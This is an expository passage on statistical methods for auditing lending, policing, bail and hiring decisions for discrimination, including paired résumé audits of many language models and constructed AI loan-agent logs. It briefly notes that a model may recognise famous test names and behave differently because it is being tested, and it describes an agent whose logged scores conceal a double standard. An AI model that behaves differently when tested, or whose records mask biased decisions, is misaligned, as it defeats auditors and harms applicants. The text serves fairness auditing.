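Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose a method that does this, called risk-adjusted regression. It has three steps:

1. Use all the available records to estimate each person's risk, $\hat R$.
2. Compare the decisions that different groups receive at the same estimated risk.
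3. Calculate how much the result could change if the estimates are wrong because of something missing from the records.

The second step fits a model such as

$$\log\frac{\Pr(D=1)}{\Pr(D=0)} = \alpha_g + f(\hat R)$$

Here $D$ is 1 for people who receive the decision, and $f$ describes how the decision depends on risk. If $\alpha_g$ differs between groups, people with the same estimated risk have different chances of receiving the decision.

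Adjusting for every recorded variable, the usual alternative, can hide a disparity. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court found it unlawful for a company to require a high-school diploma for certain promotions, because the requirement excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. A regression that adjusted for having a diploma would have compared Black and white employees with the same diploma status, and could have shown no difference.

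Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, work through a simplified version of the case. Only employees with a diploma can be promoted, and their chance of promotion averages 50% and rises with experience. Suppose 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have a diploma, and experience is the same in both groups. The promotion rates are then 35% and 15%. Adjusting for experience leaves the 20-point gap unchanged. Adjusting for the diploma as well removes the gap, an error called included-variable bias. A risk-adjusted regression counts the diploma only to the extent that it predicts good performance.

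Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York City. The odds that officers frisked a stopped Black or Hispanic person were about 1.7 times the odds for a stopped white person, even though stopped white people were more likely to have a weapon. Adjusting for everything on the officers' forms reduced this ratio to about 1.2. Adjusting only for the estimated risk of carrying a weapon gave a substantially higher ratio than 1.2.

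They also tested the method on artificial stops in which race had no direct effect on frisks. Officers responded to other details, some of which were more common in stops of minorities but poorly predicted who had a weapon. At equal risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black people as for white people, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people. The ordinary regression found almost no disparity, while the risk-adjusted regression gave almost exactly these values. The method therefore detects unequal treatment that doesn't depend on race itself, which matters for software that never receives anyone's race.

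### Tainted records

Risk-adjusted regression depends heavily on the outcome that the auditor uses to estimate risk. The hospital's rule followed predicted cost, so an auditor who also used predicted cost to measure risk would have built the bias into the adjustment and found no unjustified gap.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a variable can make a model's estimates worse when the model predicts a stand-in for the true outcome. For example, a person's neighbourhood may strongly predict arrest because police patrol it heavily, but reveal little about crime once the model includes the person's criminal record. The paper's rule is to leave a variable out if, given the other variables, it is positively related to the stand-in and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. The rule is hard to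 apply because the auditor has to know something about the true outcome, which the records don't include.

The variables can be biased too. Grossman and colleagues point out that if police officers record signs of risk in a biased way, ignoring some of those records could give a better estimate. An AI agent's log could have the same problem if it contains the agent's own notes. Suppose a loan agent writes "unstable employment" more readily about applicants from one group. An auditor who adjusts for that note treats part of the agent's judgement as a fact about the applicant. The original application is safer to use, although it may contain other people's biased judgements, such as a manager's reference.

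The third step of the method deals with missing information. In the newer version, the auditor assumes a limit on how far the estimated risks differ from the true ones on average, then finds the largest and smallest disparities consistent with that limit and the recorded outcomes. If the disparity has the same sign throughout this range, errors within the limit can't explain it. The auditor still has to judge how large the errors could be.

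### Estimating the outcomes nobody saw

The selective labels problem remains. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used differences between judges to address it. They trained an algorithm to predict pretrial misconduct from defendants' charges and criminal histories, without using race. It recommended release for 73% of defendants, the same share that New York City's judges released.

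Their data covered 595,186 cases, which the courts had assigned more or less at random to 268 judges. No judge released everybody, so the researchers couldn't observe how every defendant would behave if released. Instead, they looked at how outcomes changed from stricter judges to more lenient ones and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released.

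They then compared the algorithm's recommendations for white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. The algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for the white defendants, about three-quarters of the raw gap of 10.4 points. Most of the difference came from defendants who would commit misconduct if released. In this group, the algorithm recommended release for an estimated 65% or so of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants.

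If Arnold and colleagues had used only the defendants whom judges released, the estimated gap would have been 1.2 points smaller. Selective labels made little difference in New York, but judges there released most defendants. A lender that approves one applicant in five would have to extend the trend much further, and the result would depend much more on the trend's assumed shape.

Grossman and colleagues object that this measure of discrimination itself suffers from infra-marginality. In their example, low-risk defendants have a 10% chance of misconduct and high-risk defendants have a 40% chance. A judge releases everyone at low risk and detains everyone at high risk. One group has 70 low-risk and 30 high-risk defendants, while the other has 60 and 40:

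| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would behave if released | 81 | 78 |
| Share of these whom the judge releases | 63 of 81 (78%) | 54 of 78 (69%) |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 19 | 22 |
| Share of these whom the judge releases | 7 of 19 (37%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |

The measure gives a gap of about 10 points against the second group, although the judge applies the same rule to everybody and predicts risk as well as anyone could. The objection applies to the New York result. The estimated misconduct rates differed by 9 points, so a single, accurate threshold could have produced some of the 7.9-point gap. Arnold and colleagues deliberately count such gaps as discrimination, because their definition includes accurate statistical discrimination. The figure is therefore not evidence of different thresholds for the two groups.

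Their method for estimating missing outcomes is useful whichever definition an auditor prefers. An auditor could apply it only to people with scores near the cut-off and check whether the same score means the same risk in both groups. A follow-up paper, *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025), used these methods to build new algorithms. These had no gap by the researchers' own measure and predicted misconduct more accurately, because they corrected for selective labels.

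### A constructed log from an AI loan agent

The following log is constructed, so the right answers are known. An AI agent decides on 10,000 loan applications from group A and 10,000 from group B. Each applicant has one of four probabilities of repaying:

| Probability of repaying | Group A | Group B in cases 1 and 2 | Group B in case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 0.85 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
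| 0.75 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

Group A's share of applicants rises steadily with the probability of repaying in all three cases, so the monotone likelihood ratio property holds. Case 4 uses two new groups. Half of group C has a probability of 0.95 and half has 0.60, while 70% of group D has 0.85 and 30% has 0.60. The results assume that borrowers repay exactly as often as their probabilities predict:

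| Case | Thresholds | Approved | Repaid | Outcome test | Robust outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.70, B 0.80 | A 90%, B 50% | A 87.2%, B 89.0% | against B (right) | against B (right) |
| 2 | 0.70 for both | A 90%, B 80% | A 87.2%, B 83.75% | against A (wrong) | inconclusive |
| 3 | A 0.70, B 0.80 | A 90%, B 30% | A 87.2%, B 86.7% | against A (wrong) | inconclusive (misses a double standard against B) |
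| 4 | 0.80 for both | C 50%, D 70% | C 95%, D 85% | against C (wrong) | against C (wrong) |

In case 1, the agent approves group A's applicants at 0.75 but rejects group B's. This removes the weakest borrowers from group B, so its repayment rate rises 1.8 points above group A's. The auditor needs many loans to detect a gap this small. With a tenth as many applicants, chance would reverse the gap about one time in six.

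In case 2, both groups face the same threshold. Group B's borrowers repay less often only because fewer of them are far above it. The ordinary outcome test therefore wrongly indicates a double standard against group A, while the benchmark test indicates one against group B. Because these results conflict, the robust outcome test correctly reports no double standard against either group.

The agent in case 3 has the same double standard as in case 1, but group B now has fewer very safe applicants. Under a common threshold of 0.70, group B's borrowers would repay 80% of the time. The stricter threshold raises this to 86.7%, slightly below group A's 87.2%. The robust outcome test is therefore inconclusive, as it was for the fair agent in case 2.

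Case 4 is a false accusation because the monotone likelihood ratio property doesn't hold. If the groups are the same size, group C makes up 63% of the applicants at 0.60, none at 0.85 and all of them at 0.95. Half of group C's applicants are poor risks and the rest are excellent, so the agent approves fewer of them, and those it approves repay more often.

If the log contains these true probabilities, the auditor doesn't need either test. The auditor can find the double standard in cases 1 and 3 by comparing decisions for applicants at 0.75, where the agent approves everyone from group A and no one from group B. The same comparison shows no double standard in case 2. In case 4, the agent approves everyone above 0.80 and rejects everyone below it, so there is no sign of a double standard there either.

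A real log would contain the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose the agent applies a cut-off of 0.70 to everybody but understates group B's probabilities by 0.07. It then scores group B applicants whose true probability is 0.75 at 0.68 and rejects them. Its decisions are exactly those of case 1, but the log shows a single cut-off and no exceptions, so an auditor who trusted the scores would find nothing wrong.

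The robust outcome test would still detect this double standard because it ignores the scores. A calibration check, which uses the scores, would also detect it and could reveal the cause, so the two are most useful together. Group B's borrowers with a score of 0.78 repay 85% of the time, and those with 0.88 repay 95%, so the scores understate their chances of repaying. The auditor can't see whether the rejected applicants with a score of 0.68 would have repaid, but could reasonably suspect that the agent understated their chances too.

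### One model used by many firms

The threshold test doesn't need recorded scores, but it does need units comparable to North Carolina's police departments. The obvious choice is the firms that use the same AI agent. They attract different applicants and approve different shares of them, just as police departments stop different drivers and search different shares of them.

If firms share a model, there could be enough observations even with only two groups. Suppose the model applies the same threshold to a given group in every firm. With two groups and $D$ firms, the risk distributions have $2D + 2$ unknowns and the thresholds have two, while there are $4D$ observed rates. With two firms, there would be as many observed rates as unknowns, and with more firms there would be more observed rates than unknowns.

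The assumption of a shared threshold may fail, however, because firms write their own instructions and set their own cut-offs. An employer that always interviews ten people, for example, has a higher threshold when its applicants are stronger. The test's other main assumption, that the groups differ in the same way at every firm, is also doubtful. A bank that advertises mainly to graduates may attract unusually safe applicants from one group and typical ones from another.

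Different settings of the same agent would be a better substitute than different firms, because they change the approval rate without changing the applicants. In the constructed log, lowering group B's threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 raises approvals from 5,000 to 8,000 and repaid loans from 4,450 to 6,700. The same subtraction used for strict and lenient loan examiners shows that 2,250 of the 3,000 extra loans are repaid, a marginal repayment rate of 75%.

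The agent does not have to follow the requested cut-off exactly, and many language models don't. But monotonicity can fail if new instructions also change how the agent ranks applicants.

### Noisy answers and model updates

A language model may approve an application on one run and reject it on the next, or change its answer when the instructions are reworded. Gaebler and Goel's robust outcome test tolerates this noise if it is equal for both groups, but can mislead if the agent is less consistent with one of them.

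In another constructed example, half the men and half the women are 95% likely to repay, and the rest are 60% likely to. The agent approves all the safer men and none of the riskier ones. It judges women less consistently, approving 90% of the safer women and 15% of the riskier ones. Overall, it approves 50% of men and 52.5% of women, and the approved men repay 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the approved women. The robust outcome test therefore indicates a double standard against men. But the agent also turns away a tenth of the safer women and none of the equally safe men. No pair of thresholds, one for each sex, can describe this agent, because it is stricter with women among safer applicants and with men among riskier ones.

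Auditors can measure this noise much more easily in an AI agent than in a person. They can submit the same file many times, reword the instructions, and record how often the agent approves. That rate matters less to applicants, who usually get only one answer. Repeating the test with files at different levels of risk shows how each group's probability of approval changes with risk.

Updates cause a different problem, because a log that covers several months may combine decisions by several versions of a model. Suppose both groups have group A's distribution of risk, and an update raises the threshold for everyone from 0.70 to 0.80. If 80% of one group's applications arrive before the update and 80% of the other's arrive after it, the combined log shows this:

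| | Mostly before the update | Mostly after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 86% | 74% |
| Repaid | 87.8% | 89.9% |

The robust outcome test indicates a double standard against the second group, even though everyone who applied on the same day faced the same threshold. The remedy is to record the model version and instructions with every decision and to test each combination separately. Each test then covers fewer decisions, so small gaps in repayment are harder to distinguish from chance.

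It may also take years to learn whether a loan is repaid, and by then the lender may have replaced the model that approved it. An auditor can run the current version on old applications and use the repayments already on record, but only for applicants whom the earlier version approved. If the new version is more lenient, the borrowers closest to its threshold will often be people whom the old one rejected, and there is no record of whether they would have repaid.

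## Fourteen language models screening résumés

An auditor can run a paired test on a new model without waiting years for outcomes. The auditor only has to change the name on an application and see whether the model's answer changes. Economists have long used this test on human employers, and their results provide a baseline for language models.

### Employers as a baseline

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names such as Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than equivalent résumés with distinctively Black names such as Lakisha and Jamal, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024). Callbacks were rare, so the gap was only about 3.2 percentage points.

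Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies (*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, 2022). Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a Black name reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An average gap near zero can therefore hide double standards that run in opposite directions at different companies.

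A paired test detects both taste-based and statistical discrimination. Kline and colleagues note that each typically involves disparate treatment, which US civil rights law prohibits in hiring.

### Callbacks from fourteen models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen language models the employers' task. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name, both from the lists used in the field experiments. Each model saw one applicant at a time, with instructions to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

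Most pairs contribute nothing to the gap, because the model accepts both applicants or rejects both. The gap comes entirely from discordant pairs, in which only one applicant gets a callback. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, called back only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The callback gap is therefore

$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 0.0212$$

or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. If race made no difference, the 1,396 discordant pairs would split like coin tosses. Chance would then typically produce a difference of about 37 between the two counts, far less than the actual 510. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used, formalises this comparison.

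The table gives the results in percentage points. A positive gap favours white names over Black names, or men over women. Callback rates and pair counts come from the race audit.

| Model | Callback rate | Only white name called back | Only Black name called back | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
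| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | not reported |
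| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Race gaps of up to 0.35 points and gender gaps of up to 0.11 points are within the margin of error. By that standard, nine of the thirteen newer models favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. The results for Gemini and Grok are weak and disappear after a correction for testing fourteen models at once. Ten of the twelve newer models with gender results favoured women, and the other two showed no clear gap.

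Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed between generations of models. They suggest that alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training, first pushed models towards favouring minorities and later towards neutrality. The evidence for a reversal is thin, because the older generation consists of one model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which accepted 91% of applicants and so screened out very few. The study also did not compare any model before and after alignment training. The researchers argue for a common cause on the grounds that models which favour white names also tend to favour men. That pattern also depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the twelve newer models with both results, the racial and gender gaps are essentially uncorrelated.

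The evidence that most newer models do not favour white names on this task is much stronger, since it covers models from eight developers. But the task simplified hiring, because each posting gave the company, job title, location and date but no description of the work. GPT-oss-120b also called back 13% of applicants in the race audit and 45% in the gender audit, although the researchers built the profiles in the same way. They do not explain the difference, which means the model did not have a stable threshold across the two runs.

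Names can also have an effect when the race gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two applicants in 7% of pairs, but the differences nearly cancelled out. Close to half of GPT-oss-120b's callbacks went to applicants whose counterparts it rejected. Some of these differences may be noise unrelated to names.

### From a callback gap to a threshold

Suppose an agent calls back white-named applicants if it estimates their chance of doing the job well at $t_W$ or more, and Black-named applicants if it estimates theirs at $t_B$ or more. The two applicants in a pair have the same qualifications, so both groups have the same risk distribution. The callback gap is the share of pairs between the two thresholds:

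$$\text{gap} = \Pr(t_W \le R < t_B) \approx f(t)\,(t_B - t_W)$$

Here $f(t)$ is the height of the risk distribution near the thresholds. The gap is roughly the shift in threshold times the concentration of applicants near the thresholds.

The discordant pairs are therefore the marginal applicants, and an auditor running a paired test can read their files. In the study of loan examiners, researchers could work out marginal borrowers' average results but couldn't identify the individual borrowers.

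The same difference in thresholds can produce very different callback gaps. Suppose the agent requires an estimate of 50% for white names and 53% for Black names, and an auditor submits 1,000 pairs for each of two jobs. For the first job, many applicants are borderline, and 60 pairs have estimates between 50% and 53%, so the gap is 6 percentage points. Most applicants for the second job are clearly suitable, so only 5 pairs fall in that range and the gap is half a point. An auditor who looked only at the gaps would think the double standard was twelve times worse for the first job, even though it is the same for both.

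This problem affects comparisons between models, because they had very different callback rates. To see how much it could matter, suppose every decision-maker's estimates follow a bell curve. The callback rate then determines how many applicants are near the threshold, and the gap determines how far the threshold shifts:

| Decision-maker | Callback rate | Gap | Implied shift in threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
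| Large US employers (Kline and colleagues) | 24% | 2.1 points for white names | 0.07 standard deviations |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 2.12 points for white names | 0.13 standard deviations |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 3.01 points for Black names | 0.08 standard deviations |

GPT-3.5-turbo and the employers have almost the same gap, but the implied shift is about twice as large for GPT-3.5-turbo, because it accepts 91% of applicants and so has few near its threshold. Its shift is also larger than Llama 3.1 8B's, even though Llama 3.1 8B has the bigger gap. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows whether the estimates follow a bell curve.

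A shift in threshold alone can't explain the results, because it would make every discordant pair favour the same group, and 443 of GPT-3.5-turbo's favoured the Black-named applicant. Individual names seem to push the model's answer in both directions, and the gap measures only their net effect. The test also can't show whether a name changes the threshold or the model's estimate of the applicant, because either would change who gets a callback in the same way.

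If a screening system produces scores, an auditor can see how far each applicant is from the cut-off. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a method that replaces the signs of group membership in each person's file with those of the favoured group and scores the file again. In a test on census records, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed by their group membership. Reviewing the same number by group alone found 6%. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because Barach used the same rescoring to define who had been harmed. It still shows why an auditor should measure bias relative to the cut-off. A small change in score can reverse the result for a borderline applicant, while a larger one makes no difference to somebody far below the cut-off.

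### Passing one test and failing the other

Unlike a paired test, in which both applications have the same content, an outcome test can reveal whether an agent misjudges content that differs between real groups of applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. In each group, half have an 80% chance of doing it well and half have a 65% chance. The agent ignores names and accepts everyone whose chance it estimates at 60% or more. But it subtracts 10 percentage points for a career break, which makes no difference to performance. No man has had a break, while 40 women have, 20 in each half.

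The agent accepts all the men but rejects the 20 women with a career break whose true chance of doing the job well is 65%, because it estimates that chance at 55%. Of the people it accepts, 72.5% of the men and 74.4% of the women do the job well. The robust outcome test therefore indicates a double standard against women, since the agent accepts fewer of them and those it accepts do better. A paired test detects no difference in treatment, because changing the name on an application never changes the agent's answer.

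The opposite can also happen, as with a conference chair who uses prestige accurately. Suppose that 62% of men and 58% of women with a certain résumé would do the job well. An agent that estimates these rates accurately and applies a 60% threshold to everyone accepts the men and rejects the women. Every pair with that résumé is then discordant, so the paired test detects unequal treatment. But even a marginal outcome test finds no double standard, because the agent applies the same threshold to accurate estimates for both sexes.

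The paired test and the outcome test can't replace each other. The paired test is more useful here to an employer checking whether its agent breaks the law on disparate treatment, but finding out whether the agent undervalues good candidates requires data on outcomes.

A paired test also covers only the cues the auditor changes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone, and that résumés can still reveal a person's demographic identity after identifying details are removed. An agent could therefore ignore a Black-sounding name and still treat applicants worse for the way they write.

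### Teacher applications and later audits

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier audit, used much fuller applications. Gaebler and colleagues obtained 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of a recorded interview. They changed names, pronouns and other signs of race or sex to make eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Eight models then rated the applicants from 1 to 5.

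The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to white ones. The racial differences were smaller for the two models from the French company Mistral. In further tests on GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interview, or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. It also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

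GPT-3.5 favoured minority applicants and women in this audit, but white applicants and men in the one by Gao and colleagues. This is another reason to doubt that the direction of the gap simply reversed between model generations. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and they gave it different tasks. In one it rated a long application, and in the other it answered yes or no about a short profile. Because each gap was measured on a particular task, employers can't assume they would find the same gap on their own tasks.

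Gaebler and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants, which amounts to a benchmark test. With a cut-off of 5, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. With a cut-off of 4, it selected white applicants more often, and with 3 there was almost no difference. The first two estimates were too imprecise to be certain, but they illustrate how the choice of cut-off can change which group a benchmark test appears to favour. Removing names and pronouns had little effect on these comparisons, and models could still infer race and sex fairly accurately from what remained.

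Other audits disagree about both the size and the direction of the gaps:

- *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) analysed 1,416,000 choices between two candidates by 20 models, covering 177 occupations. With qualifications held equal, the models favoured women and Black candidates but disfavoured disabled ones.
- Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no bias from names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste.
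- Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but most recommended lower pay for them.
- An audit of software that retrieves résumés by their similarity to a job description found that it favoured white names in 85% of comparisons, according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Black men fared worst.

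An auditor who tested only hiring in the study by Gerszberg and colleagues would have found that these models favoured women, and would have missed the pay result. The retrieval result matters because an employer may use retrieval software to choose which résumés to give a language model.

Some of the differences between audits come from the tests rather than the models. The format of the question can affect the result as much as the name on the résumé, and a model may recognise names from famous experiments and behave differently because it is being tested.

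### Audits of real applicants

Audits of real applicants avoid artificial résumés, but they share the problems of the benchmark test. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared language models with a screening product sold by their employer, Eightfold. They used about 10,000 real applications with names and other personal details removed, and counted an applicant as selected if the model scored them at or above its median score. GPT-4o selected 77% of Asian applicants, 69% of white applicants and 66% of Black applicants. Eightfold's product selected between 64% and 67% of every racial group.

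These rates don't show that GPT-4o had a higher threshold for Black applicants, or that Eightfold's product had equal thresholds, because the groups may have differed in their qualifications for the jobs. The data include whether each applicant reached an interview or received an offer, but Anzenberg and colleagues used this information to measure the models' overall accuracy. They report selection rates by group, but not outcome rates. Even a comparison of outcomes could be misleading, because interviews and offers are employers' decisions and may be biased.

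*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4 million real applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on their group under US employment standards, which usually treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's as a warning sign. This is strong evidence of unequal results on a large scale, but not of unequal thresholds.

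### Hiring and careers after AI screening

No published study appears to have run an outcome test on an AI recruiter. But several have tracked what happened to applicants after AI interviews or assessments, and they show how close existing data come to allowing one.

The largest is a field experiment with a recruitment firm and 70,000 real applicants, reported in Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026). The experiment randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews and made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive. According to Chicago Booth, they also reported gender discrimination half as often in a survey, but that measures how applicants felt, not how well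 the hired men and women performed.

The study mainly compares the two kinds of interviewer, not groups of applicants. The firm's records on offers, retention and productivity could support an outcome test by sex or race, but the test would measure the human recruiters' thresholds, because they made the decisions. It could still show whether AI interviews increase or reduce a recruiter's double standard.

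The AI interviews changed what the recruiters learned about each applicant, so it would be a mistake to treat the AI interviewer as the lenient loan examiner and use subtraction to study the people who received the additional offers. Some people might have received an offer after an AI interview but not after a human one, and others the reverse, which would violate monotonicity.

Even when people make the decision, their thresholds may depend on an AI agent's. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an experiment with 528 participants in which people who screened résumés with help from a racially biased AI system followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. If recruiters behave like this, an outcome test on their hires would largely measure the system's threshold.

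Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, come closest to an outcome test of AI assessments. They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and collected 1,019 recorded interviews. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool both scored the interviews. The tool read only transcripts and received no information about the applicants' race or sex. It gave higher scores than the recruiters did to women and to minority applicants, most of whom were Black or Hispanic. Men made up 48% of the top quarter of applicants by the tool's scores and 63% by the recruiters' scores.

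That difference alone can't show whose standard was fairer. Avery and colleagues therefore looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later and found about 80% of them. A one-standard-deviation increase in the AI score was associated with a 7-percentage-point higher chance of having a new job or role, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' score. Only the AI score predicted which applicants held senior positions.

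The researchers then checked whether the scores predicted new jobs equally well for different groups, and found no clear difference by sex or minority status. This check compares slopes, or how much a higher score improves a person's prospects, whereas an outcome test needs to compare levels, or how well people from each group do at the same cut-off. Two groups can have identical slopes while one does better at every score, and a single cut-off then holds that group to a higher standard.

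A rough calculation from the published regressions suggests that, at a score of 3.5 out of 5, men were about 6 percentage points more likely than women to have a new job or role, and minority applicants were about 6 points less likely than others. Taken at face value, these gaps mean that a cut-off of 3.5 would be stricter for men than for women, and more lenient for minority applicants than for others. But with only about 800 applicants, chance could easily produce gaps of this size.

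The researchers looked for applicants' later jobs regardless of their scores, so they avoided most of the selective labels problem that affects loan records. But whether an applicant finds a new job depends on the decisions of other employers. If those employers discriminate against women, the AI tool will seem too lenient towards women even if it judges everyone correctly. Measures of performance at work would be better, but an employer has them only for the people it hired.

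## Five language models tested in three formats: how audit design shapes the result

Audits of the same model can disagree about which group it favours, as they did with GPT-3.5. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) traced part of this disagreement to the format of the question. Lukk wrote appeals for charitable aid, such as help with rent or medical bills, and varied the claimants' names to signal race and sex. When fourteen models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the same models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions behind white claimants. Hispanic claimants were also slightly behind, though this could be due to chance, and Black claimants did about as well as white claimants.

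Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among the claimants. When the appeals differed only in the names, most models split the money equally almost every time, and the average racial gap was $36. When Lukk disguised the test by giving each claimant a different story and rotating the names across stories, the average gap rose to $121. Some of that increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, and amounts that vary more produce larger gaps by chance.

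### Hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. For each domain, they combined 40 names with each of twelve fictional applications or patient files that Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues had published in *AgentFairBench* (2026). Five models judged them: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and the Chinese models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The models gave a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, and a ranking of four applicants in which ties were allowed. The study made 40,726 requests, including those in follow-up experiments.

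The researchers planned 36 comparisons, which covered four group differences (Black, Hispanic and Asian people against white people, and women against men) in three domains and three formats. With so many tests, one or two would probably look significant by chance, so they applied a statistical correction. No comparison survived it. The table gives some of the differences between Black and white applicants, with positive numbers favouring Black applicants:

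| Domain and format | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Lending, rating | +0.045 points | +0.016 to +0.074 |
| Triage, rating | +0.003 points | −0.015 to +0.021 |
| Hiring, yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Hiring, ranking (with extra data) | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 |

The ratings don't establish equal treatment. Black applicants scored higher in hiring and lending, by about half the margin Lukk had found. The lending result would be unlikely to occur by chance in a single comparison, but across 36 comparisons, chance would produce at least one result that strong nearly one time in ten. Morla and colleagues had tested four models on the same applications, and applicants whose names suggested white men scored lowest in every hiring result that remained significant after correction. A small ratings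 advantage for minority applicants therefore seems more likely than none.

In the yes-or-no format, the models shortlisted 56% of job applicants, and the 0.2-point gap between racial groups is about one decision out of the 600 made for each group. The narrow interval suggests that names changed very few answers. But there were only twelve applications, and perhaps none was close to the threshold. If seven were well above a model's threshold and five were well below it, the gap would be zero even if the model applied slightly different thresholds to the two groups.

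### Planted disparities and equivalence bounds

A study that finds no difference may have too little data to detect one, so Vohra and Ravikiran tested their analysis on triage rankings in which they had planted known disparities. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. Its estimates for planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 were close, at 0.08 and 0.03, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The analysis can therefore detect large disparities, but not ones as small as those in Lukk's study.

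Equivalence tests provide stronger evidence. An ordinary test asks whether a difference is distinguishable from zero, while an equivalence test asks whether it is smaller than a margin $m$ chosen beforehand. The researcher estimates the difference $\hat d$ and its standard error, and concludes that the true difference is within the margin if

$$-m < \hat d - 1.645\,\text{SE} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat d + 1.645\,\text{SE} < m$$

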